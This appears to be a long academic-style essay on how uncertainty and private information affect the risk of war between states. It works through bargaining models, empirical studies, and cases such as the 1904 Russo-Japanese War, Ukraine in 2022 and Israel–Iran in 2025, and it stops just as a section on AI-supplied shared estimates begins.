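Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that if uncertainty causes war, nobody can say beforehand which crises will end in fighting. He notes that crises often end peacefully despite uncertainty. A government that doesn't know the least its rival would accept sometimes offers too little, and the rival fights. At other times it offers more than it needed to, and the rival accepts. To explain war fully, one would have to show why some governments offer too little and others too much.

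Gartzke thinks that if governments are rational, nothing systematic can explain why some disputes become wars and others don't. Suppose democracies regularly fought harder than their rivals expected. A rational government would notice and make democracies better offers, until the pattern disappeared. A government's offers already reflect everything it knows about its rival, so the errors that remain are random. Gartzke compares this to share prices, which move only on unexpected news because traders have already acted on everything else.

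On this view, explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Statistics can still identify the many pairs of states that will not fight because they have no quarrel or cannot reach each other. But Gartzke expected predictions to do little better than chance in crises where both sides are willing to fight.

Gartzke supported this with a version of the final-offer model. Each side has an even chance of winning a war. The challenger's cost of war is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.5, and only the challenger knows it. The holder demands a share, and they fight if the challenger refuses. He calculated that the holder would demand the most that a challenger with average costs would accept, so half of these crises would end in war.

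That calculation contained a mistake, which Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected. The holder also pays for a war, so it demands less than Gartzke had assumed. Let c2 be the holder's cost of war and M the highest cost the challenger might have. For values of c2 up to M, the holder's best demand and the chance of war are

demand = 0.5 + (M − c2) / 2, and chance of war = (M − c2) / 2M.

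If c2 is 0.2 and M is 0.5, the holder demands 0.65. The challenger would rather fight if war costs it less than 0.15, which is true in 30% of cases.

| Holder's cost of war | Share the holder demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% |

The correction weakens Gartzke's original claim, because the holder's cost of war affects how often war happens even though the holder knows that cost. A researcher who knew the costs could predict roughly how many crises would end in fighting, though nobody could say which ones.

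It also makes the theory harder to test. Gartzke had hoped to check a large sample of crises against his figure of 50%. Researchers now need to know the costs of war, which they can hardly measure, and the range of costs the challenger might have. If M is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the chance of war in the example drops from 30% to 17%. A hundred crises with a true war rate of 30% could also easily include anywhere from 21 to 39 wars by chance, so a sample of that size would barely help researchers tell a cost of 0.2 from one of 0.1.

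Gartzke's argument also assumes that governments' beliefs are right on average. If leaders tend to be overconfident, as the volunteers in the 2006 wargame experiment were, their errors have a pattern that outsiders could find.

Wars over untrustworthy promises are another exception, since outsiders can often see that one state is rising. Gartzke thinks such wars are rare. He argues that a state that attacks and cripples a rising rival becomes the side that can't promise restraint, so the two should fight until one is unable to continue. Governments that foresee this would find a deal more attractive. But that may not be enough to prevent war. In the two-period example of a rising challenger, war is already decisive, and the holder still prefers it when the challenger's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.9.

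### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain allies

Most statistical studies count militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, because wars alone are too few. They also need to measure uncertainty, but being unsure who would win is different from disagreeing about it.

Suppose the challenger would win with probability 0.8 if a third power stayed out and 0.2 if it joined the holder. If both governments think the third power is equally likely to do either, both put the challenger's chance at 0.5. They are very uncertain, but they agree on the odds, so they can settle. Now suppose the challenger is 80% sure that the third power will stay out, and the holder is 80% sure that it will join. Each then puts its own chance of winning at 0.68. These chances add up to 1.36, which rules out a deal if war costs each side 0.1.

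Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, find that uncertainty about the outcome makes states more cautious. They infer uncertainty from how evenly military power is spread among all the states that might become involved, with more weight on the stronger ones. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that when uncertainty rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile and other factors stay the same, the probability of a dispute falls from 15.6% to 9.7%. The expected number of new disputes a year falls from about 11 to less than 1.

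The first figure is a drop of a little over a third and the second of more than nine tenths, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Within regions, the number of disputes falls to about a quarter, but the link with the likelihood of a dispute is not statistically significant in some models. The main weakness is that the system-wide balance of power changes slowly and for many pairs of states at once. Anything else that changed over the same decades, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, could be partly responsible.

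The result counts against the simple claim that uncertainty leads to war. It is less informative about mutual optimism, which requires two uncertain governments to lean in opposite directions about who would win. When both sides find the outcome hard to predict, leaders who dislike risk should be more willing to settle.

Secret alliances come closer to mutual optimism, and Bas and Schub treat them as a source of it in a second article from 2016. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and a secret ally would raise either one's chance of winning to 70% if its rival had none. If both have one, their chances are even again. But if each thinks there is only a 25% chance that its rival has one, each puts its own chance of winning at 65%. Neither can announce its ally without giving up the surprise.

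Secret alliances also offer a partial way round Gartzke's problem, because the treaties are now public and researchers can see what the rival could not see at the time. But states sometimes sign them because they already intend to fight. In April 1866 Prussia and Italy secretly agreed to fight Austria together if Prussia started a war within three months, and the war began in June. The alliance may have encouraged Prussia to fight, but Prussia also signed it because it already wanted a war.

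Changes of government in an allied country are less open to this objection, because a quarrel between two states seldom determines who governs a third. When an ally's ruling coalition changes, the two rivals may disagree about whether it will still help. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) reports that disputes between rivals from 1920 to 2001 became more likely after such changes. But a new coalition may really be less willing to help its ally. The ally's rival would then have reason to press harder even if everyone agreed about what the new government would do.

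### Measuring what governments believed

All these studies infer beliefs from circumstances. Irajpanah's *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration* (2023) instead analyses the wording of 188 National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the US intelligence agencies, using software to score their tone and sort their topics. Analysts were at least as uncertain about evenly matched adversaries as about unequal ones, and saw the evenly matched ones as more threatening.

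This gives some support to Bas and Schub's way of measuring uncertainty. It also conflicts with the private-information theories' implication that unequal adversaries should be harder to assess. But wording is an imperfect guide to belief, since an analyst may simply write more cautiously about a rival who could do more damage.

Kaplow and Gartzke developed another measure of uncertainty about a state's strength, which Kaplow describes in *Research*, an online summary of his work. Governments and non-profit organisations publish estimates of countries' forces and revise them when better information arrives. If an organisation credits a country with 400 combat aircraft and later corrects this to 550, outsiders had evidently been unsure of that country's strength. Kaplow and Gartzke use such revisions to test directly whether this uncertainty is associated with conflict.

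The measure misses errors that nobody corrects before a war. A count of tanks can be accurate for years without showing how well their crews will fight. The measure also reflects the estimates of outside observers, but the rival's estimate is the one that matters. Observers look harder at countries in a crisis, so conflict may cause the revisions.

In *Are You Certain?*, Schub measured how much certainty American leaders and advisers expressed in more than 850 texts from 44 Cold War crises. He argues that certainty favours peace when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders and advisers often overstate how precise their information is. This happens most when diplomatic officials have no part in making the estimate, or when the leader has no combat experience. Greater certainty can then make war more likely.

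Schub's argument fits the finding that doubt makes states cautious, and it treats misjudgement as a danger in its own right. The texts come from one government, which limits how far the argument applies. Mutual optimism depends on the sum of both sides' estimates of their chances of winning, and historians can rarely read the other side's minutes for the same week. People in meetings may also sound surer than they are because they want to win the argument.

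### Satellites and surprise

If secrets cause wars, a technology that exposes them should prevent some. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) compared pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was especially strong when both did.

In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the same two scholars explain why satellites differ from other spying. When a spy finds a gap in a rival's defences, the discovery is useful only while the rival doesn't know about it. If a government mentioned the gap in negotiations, the rival would close it, so the government is tempted to save the secret for an attack. Satellites work in the open and a government can do little to block them, so both sides can take into account what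 satellites reveal when they bargain. An attacker also knows that it can't gather a large force unseen, the way Japan gathered its fleet before attacking Pearl Harbor in 1941.

That last point concerns surprise more than mistaken estimates. As with the two gunslingers, if the advantage of striking first is large enough, there may be no division that keeps both sides from attacking. Satellites that reduce this advantage can make a deal possible again, even if neither side learns anything new about the other's strength. They would then prevent war by easing a commitment problem, so the statistics can't establish that private information was the cause.

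States that own satellites also differ from other states in ways that affect their safety. The United States and the Soviet Union had satellites first, and both also had large armies and nuclear weapons, which discourage attacks even without satellites. Early and Gartzke report that the result holds after controlling for military power, distance, alliances and rivalries. But statistical controls account only for differences that researchers measure, and wealth or stable government may lead a state both to buy satellites and to avoid serious disputes.

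Reverse causation could also make satellites look less useful than they are, because governments that expect an attack have the most reason to want them. Comparing states whose launches succeeded with states whose launches failed would give cleaner evidence, though there may be too few failures. The data also include only about a decade of widely available commercial imagery, so they provide little evidence about a world in which nearly every government can buy pictures of its neighbours.

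### Laboratory tests

Experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to buy satellites, because the researcher decides what each player knows. Quek's thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), combined experiments on both of Fearon's mechanisms with a study of East Asian wars. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) reported the experimental results. Volunteers bargained for money under different conditions, and they fought much more often when there was a commitment problem. When power was going to shift, adding private information made no significant difference to how often they fought.

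This result is the clearest evidence for Powell's view that commitment problems matter more than private information, but it doesn't show that private information is harmless between states whose relative strength is stable. The comparison with and without private information took place where a shift in power was already causing conflict. If most pairs are going to fight anyway, a second cause can't add much. A difference that is not statistically significant may also be real but too small for the sample to detect.

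A more basic limit is that laboratory games can't show how real governments come to hold different beliefs about the same army, because the experimenter gives players the rules and the odds. The games are still suited to testing the models, whose predictions depend on how the payoffs compare, not on how large they are. But players who lose a few dollars to a broken promise may be more willing to take a chance on the next one than a government whose cities are at stake.

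Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) also tested bargaining under shifting power. They found that high costs of fighting almost eliminated wars of this kind, but only when the rising player's first offer was large enough.

The same two-period example shows why both conditions matter. When war cost 0.2, the holder attacked because fighting was worth more to it than anything the challenger could concede. If war costs 0.6, fighting is worth only 0.8 to the holder, so the challenger can keep the peace by conceding 0.9 today, but not by conceding 0.5. A rising state can therefore still cause an avoidable war by conceding too little at the start.

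### Four wars

Case studies provide evidence of what particular leaders thought, which the statistics and experiments lack. The table covers four wars and separates three things that the theories treat differently.

| War | Disagreement over strength | Disagreement over resolve | Fear of future weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Japan, 1904 | Clear: both rated their chances highly enough to rule out many deals | Russia doubted that Japan would dare to attack | Japan thought its chances depended on attacking at once |
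| First World War, 1914 | Present but hard to weigh | Germany doubted Russian and British willingness to fight | Strong in Germany, which feared Russia's growing army |
| Russia and Ukraine, 2022 | Russia and many outsiders expected a quick victory, but Ukraine's own estimate is uncertain | Russia underrated Ukraine's will to fight | Russia feared closer ties between Ukraine and NATO |
| Israel and Iran, 2025 | Less visible in public evidence | Iran apparently did not expect an attack when it came | Central to Israel's public case |

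All four crises ended in war, so they can't show how often the same beliefs end in peace. Testing Gartzke's comparison of war to a coin toss would also require records of crises that ended peacefully.

The Russo-Japanese War is Fearon's best example of disagreement over strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. When Japan's leaders decided on war in February 1904, their army's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. If "almost certain" means 0.9, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.4, so no deal is possible unless the combined costs of war are at least 0.4 of what is at stake.

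Russia's confidence in its strength also affected its view of Japanese resolve. Through 1903 it made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria, largely because it thought a weaker Japan would not dare to fight. Disagreement about strength is therefore hard to separate here from disagreement about resolve. Japan's chief of staff gave even odds only for an immediate attack, which implies worse odds later. Japan therefore had a preventive motive as well as private knowledge of its army.

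The disagreement over resolve is easier to see in July 1914. Berlin discounted Russia's warnings and hoped that Britain would stay out. If this misjudgement was the whole cause of the war, German leaders should have backed down once they learned the truth, and the chancellor briefly did. After Britain's foreign secretary warned on 29 July that his country might join the war, the chancellor urged Austria overnight to accept mediation. He gave up the next evening as reports of Russia's general mobilisation came in. A government determined to fight a preventive war would not have urged mediation, and one that feared Russia's growth less might have kept trying. These events therefore support Fearon's judgement that the two mechanisms worked together.

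Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a harder test for the idea that openness prevents war. The United States publicised Russia's preparations for months, and commercial satellites photographed the troops. Before the invasion, Early and Gartzke wrote on Good Authority, a political science website, that without surprise Russia would need a large force, which could make its president, Vladimir Putin, hesitate, though exposure doesn't always stop an aggressor. Russia invaded anyway. One war doesn't refute a claim about averages, but satellites had removed the secrecy as the theory describes.

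The pictures showed the number and position of Russian troops, which Russia already knew. Russia needed facts about Ukraine, and many outsiders got these wrong too. According to press reports, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. In March 2022 Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

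If Ukraine's leaders had shared the forecast of a quick Russian victory, disagreement over strength could not explain why they fought. Suppose both sides had put Russia's chance of winning at 0.9, and war cost each side 0.1 of the value at stake. Fighting would then have been worth nothing to Ukraine, so it should have accepted almost any terms. Either its leaders were more optimistic than outsiders, or they valued independence so much that the costs of war mattered little, or they expected Russia to break any agreement. Their public statements do not show which explanation is right. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in January that the warnings were spreading panic, but he had reason to protect the economy whatever he privately believed.

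There was certainly distrust of promises. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, then seized Crimea in 2014. Russia also demanded guarantees that Ukraine would never join NATO, which suggests that it feared a Ukraine it could no longer coerce. Misjudgement best explains why Russia expected an easy war, but it doesn't explain why the fighting went on for years after both armies had seen what the other could do. The commitment problem explains that better.

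After the invasion, Gartzke and Early wrote that satellites were helping Ukrainian soldiers see where Russia was preparing to strike, which makes aggression less useful. This helped Ukraine only once the attack had begun, which is different from preventing the war.

Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 looks more like a preventive war than one caused by mutual optimism. Israel attacked on 13 June, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could have produced a nuclear weapon within a year, or even a few months. He was describing a future shift in power, and agreement about the two countries' current military strength would not have removed that fear.

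The Israeli and American governments described the danger differently, however. In March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Estimates of how soon a rival will become stronger can be as uncertain as estimates of who would win today, so private information and misjudgement can contribute to preventive wars too. A government that wants to attack also gains by making the threat sound close, so its public statements are weak evidence of what it believed.

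Iran's expectations are harder to establish. It had another round of talks with the United States planned for 15 June and seems not to have expected an attack before then, which suggests it misjudged Israel's resolve. Iran also had reason to doubt American promises. It had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and the United States left that agreement in 2018. If the Iranian government expected the same to happen again, it had less reason to offer concessions it could not easily take back.

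## Whether better information makes war less likely

Complete information prevents war in the final-offer model, because a holder that knows exactly which kind of challenger it faces offers just enough to satisfy it. This fits the inference, drawn by the political scientist Andrew Kydd in 2010, that if uncertainty causes war, information brings peace. The inference may fail when information is partial. Governments learn from spies, skirmishes and satellite pictures, which are incomplete and sometimes wrong, and a government that knows a little more may take a risk that it would have avoided in ignorance.

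### A report that is sometimes wrong

As before, a strong challenger wins a war with probability 0.75 and a weak one with probability 0.25, and war costs each side 0.1. The holder makes the safe high offer of 0.65 if it is more than about 71% sure that the challenger is strong, and otherwise gambles on the low offer of 0.15. Now suppose the holder first gets a secret report on whether the challenger is strong or weak, and the report is right with probability a.

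Suppose the holder initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely. Without a report, it makes the low offer, and war happens half the time. A report of strength raises its belief that the challenger is strong to a. If a is below 0.71, the holder still makes the low offer, and the chance of war doesn't change. If a is higher, the holder makes the high offer after a report of strength. War then happens only when the challenger is strong and the report is wrong, which has probability 0.5 × (1 − a).

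Now suppose the holder starts 80% sure that the challenger is strong. Without a report it makes the high offer, and peace is certain. After a report of weakness, its belief that the challenger is strong falls to

0.8(1 − a) / [0.8(1 − a) + 0.2a].

If a is 0.8, this is exactly 0.5, so the holder makes the low offer. In 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, the challenger is strong and the report is wrong, and war always follows.

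| Chance that the report is right | Risk of war if the holder starts at 50% | Risk of war if the holder starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 8% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The report's effect on the risk of war depends on what the holder would have done without it. A holder that would have gambled on a low offer may learn that it should not. A cautious holder would have avoided war by offering every challenger what a strong one requires, but partial knowledge tempts it to offer less. In the last column, the risk of war peaks at about 31%, when a is about 0.62 and the report is only just reliable enough for the holder to act on.

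The cautious holder wants the report even though it brings a risk of war, because with a at 0.8 the report raises its average payoff from 0.35 to about 0.40. This gain comes from the weak challenger, whose average payoff falls from 0.65 to 0.25. Averaged over both kinds of challenger, the challenger loses 0.08 and the holder gains 0.048. The extra wars destroy the difference of 0.032.

Partial knowledge is less dangerous when war is more costly. If war cost each side 0.25, the cautious holder would ignore any report that was right less than 80% of the time, and the risk of war could not exceed 16%.

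In a 2012 article, Philip Arena and Scott Wolford model a government that chooses how much to spend on arms and how much on intelligence about its rival. More spending on intelligence makes its information more accurate. They show that a rational government may choose a level of intelligence spending at which some possible reports would make war more likely than if it had gathered no intelligence.

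### Learning from skirmishes

*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) tests whether better information makes war less likely, using a model with many possible levels of strength. The holder of the disputed good thinks its chance of winning a war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, while the challenger knows the true figure. Before making a final offer, the holder watches a skirmish, which it wins with the same probability as it would win the war. The signal could also come from a military exercise or a foreign war fought with the same weapons.

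Suppose war costs each side 0.1. With no skirmish, the holder does best to demand 0.9. The challenger refuses whenever the holder's true chance of winning is below 0.8, so the risk of war is 80%. If the holder loses a skirmish, it cuts its demand to 0.7, and the challenger refuses only when the holder's chance is below 0.6. But the defeat has made such low chances much more likely, so the risk of war rises to 84% despite the smaller demand.

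Bad news raises the risk of war in this way whenever the combined costs of war are below a quarter of the prize. When the costs exceed three quarters of the prize, good news can raise the risk, because the holder responds by demanding more. In both cases, the holder has an even chance of getting the kind of news that makes war more likely.

William Reed found in 2003 that a holder with a narrower range of beliefs is less likely to end up at war, if its average belief stays the same. Fey replies that a real signal also changes the average, and therefore the holder's demand. A signal can even make the holder less certain. Suppose the holder is 75% sure that the challenger is weak, and would win 80% of battles against a weak challenger and 60% against a strong one. After losing a skirmish, it is only 60% sure that the challenger is weak.

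No matter how many skirmishes provide signals, most of the possible results raise the risk of war if its costs are low enough. With five signals, the risk can rise at least five times in six. But for any given costs, the risk eventually falls to zero as signals accumulate. Letting the holder make an extra offer before a single skirmish doesn't help, at least when the costs are small and equal, because in equilibrium every challenger refuses the offer and waits.

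These results are weaker evidence against the usual inference than they first appear. In the example with costs of 0.1 each, the holder is as likely to win the skirmish as to lose it, and a victory lowers the risk of war to 67%, so on average the skirmish lowers the risk from 80% to about 76%. The costs at which most signals raise the risk of war are so low that war was almost certain anyway, so the risk could rise only a little. The earlier example of the cautious holder is stronger evidence, because the average risk of war rises from zero to 16%.

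Fey concludes that statistical studies looking for one average effect of information may find no effect or may contradict each other. That would help explain the mixed evidence on whether uncertainty about strength is linked to war.

### When a state can study its own strength

Governments often have to find out how strong they are, whereas the usual models assume that the challenger already knows. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) write in *Learning When to Fight* that one purpose of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999 was to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should be. In their model, neither side knows the challenger's strength at first. The challenger can spend resources to learn it in secret, and the holder then makes a final offer without knowing whether the challenger has done so.

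Suppose the challenger's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.35 to 0.65, and war costs each side 0.1. An uninformed challenger would accept an offer of 0.40, because war is worth 0.40 to it on average. But that offer also gives it the most reason to investigate. Half the time it would discover that war is worth more than 0.40, by 0.075 on average, so the knowledge is worth 0.0375. If the holder offers 0.45 instead, the knowledge is worth only about 0.017, because the challenger is less likely to find a reason to refuse.

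| Cost of learning | Chance that the challenger learns | Holder's offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100% | 0.45 | 33% |
| 0.030 | 90% | 0.42 | 40% |
| 0.037 | 86% | 0.40 | 43% |
| 0.040 | 0% | 0.40 | 0% |

War is most likely when the cost of learning is moderate, even though the challenger learns less often than when the cost is low. A challenger bears a higher cost only if it expects a worse offer, so in equilibrium the offer falls as the cost rises. A lower offer leads to war more often when the challenger turns out to be strong, and this outweighs the small drop in how often it learns. Once learning costs more than it could ever be worth, neither side has private information and they settle.

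Gibilisco and colleagues find a different danger when the initial uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war. Suppose the challenger's chance of winning could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and war costs each side 0.05. A challenger that has learned nothing will refuse any offer below 0.45, but the other side's best offer to a challenger that has learned its strength is only 0.15. If the cost of learning is low, every challenger learns, and the risk of war is about 88%. If the cost is slightly higher, about a third of challengers do not learn. They all refuse the offer of 0.15, though some would have accepted it if they had learned how weak they were, and the risk of war rises to about 92%.

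In this case private information makes peace more likely, because weak challengers learn from it that they should settle. But the holder doesn't know whether the challenger is informed. A challenger that has learned nothing would gain from showing this, since the holder would then offer 0.45, but ignorance would be hard to prove.

### Knowing what the prize is worth

A government may also be unsure how much it would gain by prevailing. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a crisis without bargaining, in which each side can only hold out or give way. The longer both hold out, the greater the chance of a disaster that neither controls. If one side gives way, it gets a payoff of 1 and its rival gets 1 plus the value it places on the prize. After a disaster, both get nothing.

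Suppose two sides in a crisis hold out for a prize until one gives way or a disaster happens. The prize is worth between 0 and 10 to each side, with every value equally likely, and each side loses 1 in a disaster. If neither side knows its own value, each acts as if the prize were worth 5. A side is then willing to hold out a little longer only if the chance that its rival gives way in that time is at least a fifth of the chance of disaster. In equilibrium each side gives way at exactly that rate, so at any moment the crisis is two fifths as likely to end with a side giving way as with a disaster. The chance of peace is therefore 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%. If each side instead knows exactly what the prize is worth to itself but not to its rival, the chance of peace rises to 53%.

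A side that learns the prize is worth little gives way sooner, and one that learns it is worth a lot holds out longer, so learning does not make the two sides more cautious on average. But a crisis ends as soon as either side gives way, so the earlier concessions matter more. Sorokin and Winter prove that this holds for any improvement in both sides' knowledge of their own stakes, provided that the two start out alike and their stakes are independent. Both sides are also better off on average, partly because the side with more to gain prevails.

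Raising the stakes makes peace less likely. In one example, the average value of the prize rises from a half to two thirds, and the chance of peace falls from 87% to 81%. Measures that only slow the approach of disaster, as a hotline or a buffer zone might, do not change the chance of peace in this model, because both sides respond by holding out longer.

The result does not cover a crisis in which both sides are unsure of the same thing, such as how much oil a disputed field contains. In such a crisis, each side could learn from the other's estimate. The model also leaves out compromise, which is the main alternative to war in most disputes.

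### Why states keep each other guessing

The uncertainty discussed so far comes from outside, but Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) argue in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* that states create it themselves. In their models, neither side begins with private information. Each decides how much to invest in its forces, and then they bargain. States in these models have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

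Suppose a weak challenger can secretly make itself strong by spending 0.1 on arms. If the holder were sure the challenger had armed, it would offer 0.65, and the challenger could save the money and take the offer anyway. If the holder were sure the challenger had not armed, it would offer 0.15, and the challenger could arm and fight for 0.65. Neither choice is stable if the holder can predict it, so in equilibrium the challenger arms at random, about 71% of the time. This leaves the holder indifferent between its two offers, and it makes the high one 80% of the time. War follows when an armed challenger gets the low offer, which happens in about one case in seven.

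Neither side in this example would gain from openness. If the holder could see whether the challenger armed, the challenger would always arm and the holder would always offer 0.65. There would be no war, but the resources this saved would go into extra weapons. The challenger would still end up with 0.55 after paying for its arms, and the holder with 0.35, exactly what each gets on average under secrecy.

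Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power. It also means that a better spy satellite can change the facts it is meant to uncover, since the rival can respond by building something different.

Openness does more good when a state can strike before its rival's weapons are ready. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) studies a state that could shift the balance of power quickly by arming. If its rival can see everything, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and there is peace. If the state might arm undetected, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that it has done so. Israel's attack on Iran in 2025 resembles the second case, since Israel and the United States, which both bombed Iran, had publicly described its nuclear work differently.

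States also do not always want to reduce uncertainty, even when they easily could. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have found many easy ways to reveal their strength credibly. In a 2016 dissertation, Lindsey argues that states will often neither disclose information about themselves nor gather it about their opponents, and that uncertainty can therefore still lead to war even when states are able to gather information.

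One possible reason for the silence is that a strong challenger in the final-offer model gains nothing by revealing its strength. If it proves its strength, it gets 0.65, because the holder then offers exactly what war is worth to the challenger. If it keeps quiet, it also gets 0.65, either from a high offer or by fighting. Even a slight military disadvantage from disclosure is therefore enough to stop it. This depends on the holder having all the bargaining power. A strong challenger that could bargain for part of the gains from avoiding war would have more reason to show its strength.

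### What a mediator can do

In all these examples, the chance of war depends on who makes offers and when. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, ask whether any bargaining procedure could eliminate the risk of war. They allow any number of offers, any kind of communication, and mediation or arbitration. They require only that each side can reject a settlement and fight.

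Their method relies on a theorem from economics called the revelation principle. Whatever the procedure, each government's behaviour depends on what it privately knows, so a neutral clerk who was told both sides' secrets could work out what the procedure would have led to. If neither side could do better by acting differently in the original procedure, neither can do better by lying to the clerk. To show that no procedure can guarantee peace, it is therefore enough to show that no clerk can do so without giving one side a reason to lie.

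If peace is certain, a government runs no risk by exaggerating its strength. So if the clerk gave strong challengers a better settlement than weak ones, every weak challenger would claim to be strong. A procedure that guarantees peace must therefore give both kinds the same settlement on average. In the example with two equally likely kinds of challenger, that settlement must be at least 0.65 to satisfy the strong one. But the holder thinks it has a 0.5 chance of winning, and war is worth 0.40 to it. Together the two sides need at least 1.05 and there is only 1 to divide, so no procedure can guarantee peace.

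The general condition resembles Wittman's test, applied to the most confident government that might exist on each side. No procedure can guarantee peace if

(estimate of the strongest possible challenger) + (estimate of the strongest possible holder) > 1 + c1 + c2.

At least one procedure can guarantee peace if the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to no more than 1 plus the total cost of war. In the example of the two armies that are each secretly strong or weak, the estimates add up to 1.40, so war would have to cost at least 0.40 in total before any procedure could guarantee peace.

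Before the cautious holder receives its secret report, it is 80% sure that the challenger is strong. The estimates then add up to 1.10, which is below 1.2, so a procedure that guarantees peace exists. After a report of weakness that is right 80% of the time, the holder is only 50% sure that the challenger is strong. The estimates now add up to 1.25, and a mediator can no longer be sure of securing peace.

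A third party can close the gap with a subsidy. In the example where 1.05 is needed, it could add 0.05 to the holder's share if the holder settles. But when the costs of war are low and uncertainty is large, the subsidy may have to be nearly as large as the prize.

Peace is easier to reach when the only secret is what war would cost each side. Suppose both know that the challenger would win with probability 0.6. An arbitrator can propose that the challenger get 0.6 of what is in dispute and the holder 0.4. Both prefer this to war whatever their costs, so the arbitrator doesn't need to know them. But the settlement gives a more resolved government no more than a less resolved one. Fey and Ramsay show that any procedure in which more resolved governments expect to do better carries some risk of war. A challenger that thinks its resolve entitles it to more than 0.6 may therefore refuse to use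 the arbitrator.

A mediator who can't guarantee peace may still be able to reduce the risk of war. Suppose the two kinds of challenger are equally likely, and the challenger tells a mediator in confidence which kind it is. If it claims to be weak, the mediator proposes giving it 0.35. If it claims to be strong, the mediator proposes 0.65 with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends the talks, and war follows. A weak challenger gets 0.15 from war, so by lying it would average 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.35. It gets the same by telling the truth, so it has no reason to lie. The holder can infer from the proposal which kind it faces, and would do no better by fighting. The risk of war is 30%, compared with 50% when the holder makes its own low offer.

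This works only if both sides stop negotiating when the mediator ends the talks. Once the talks fail, the holder knows it faces a strong challenger and would like to offer 0.65. If everyone expected that offer, every weak challenger would claim to be strong. The holder also gets only 0.44 on average with a mediator, compared with 0.50 from its own gamble, so a holder able to make a final offer would not invite a mediator.

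Mediation may also change what states do before a crisis. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues argue in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (2013) that the risk of war discourages states from entering disputes, so an institution that reduces this risk may encourage them to start disputes and arm for them. A mediator could therefore increase the number of crises and weapons overall, even if it settles most of the crises it handles.

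### Which information helps

War is harder to avoid after news about strength than after news about costs. If the challenger discovers that it is stronger than it thought, war becomes better for it and worse for the holder. If it discovers that war would cost it less, war becomes better for it but no worse for the holder. In the model of Gibilisco and colleagues, more initial uncertainty about strength never lowers the risk of war. More uncertainty about the challenger's costs can lower the risk if the uncertainty is already large and learning is moderately costly. The challenger then has more reason to investigate, and sometimes finds that it should accept an offer it would otherwise have refused.

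Whether information is public also matters. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups whose members meet generation after generation, each knowing only a possibly mistaken impression of the last encounter. Some groups are always aggressive, and the others want peace if they feel safe. When members of a peaceful group can send a costly private reassurance, new conflicts start less often but last as long as before. If these messages sometimes leak, the leaks form a public record. A leaked success can lead to permanent peace, but a leaked failure can make later generations permanently distrustful. Private channels are therefore safer unless the public is ready to forgive after a single success. These messages concern intentions, so the result may not carry over to estimates of military strength.

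Informing only one side can make peace more or less likely. If two sides start out alike, Sorokin and Winter find that a small improvement in one side's knowledge of its own stakes raises the chance of peace by half as much as improving both sides' knowledge. If the two start out unequal, improving one side's knowledge can lower the chance of peace. In their example, one side knows exactly what the prize is worth to it, and the other has only a vague idea. The poorly informed side gives way almost at once, so peace is nearly certain, but that side loses the prize. If it too learned the prize's exact value to it, it would sometimes hold out, and the chance of peace would fall to 87%. Information about strength can carry a similar danger. In Fey and Ramsay's example of states with gas masks, full knowledge on one side ends the uncertainty that kept both from attacking.

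Evidence that every government can see at once avoids this imbalance. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev's 2025 study of how gunpowder artillery spread in the fifteenth century. Early uncertainty about how well cannon worked increased conflict, and later battlefield demonstrations reduced conflict by bringing states' beliefs into line.

Partial information can be worse than none when a cautious state would otherwise have conceded enough to keep the peace. The holder that began 80% sure of facing a strong challenger would need a report that is right about 94% of the time to bring the risk of war below 5%, and only a perfect report would make peace as certain as it was with no report. The holder that began at 50% benefits from any report that is right more than 71% of the time.

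## Whether AI can give rivals estimates they would both accept

The cautious holder risked war because it alone had a report, and the report was sometimes wrong. An estimate that both rivals have, and that each knows the other has, should be safer because they would bargain from the same figure. Some scholars hope advanced AI will supply such an estimate.

### Forecasts that agree when aims do not

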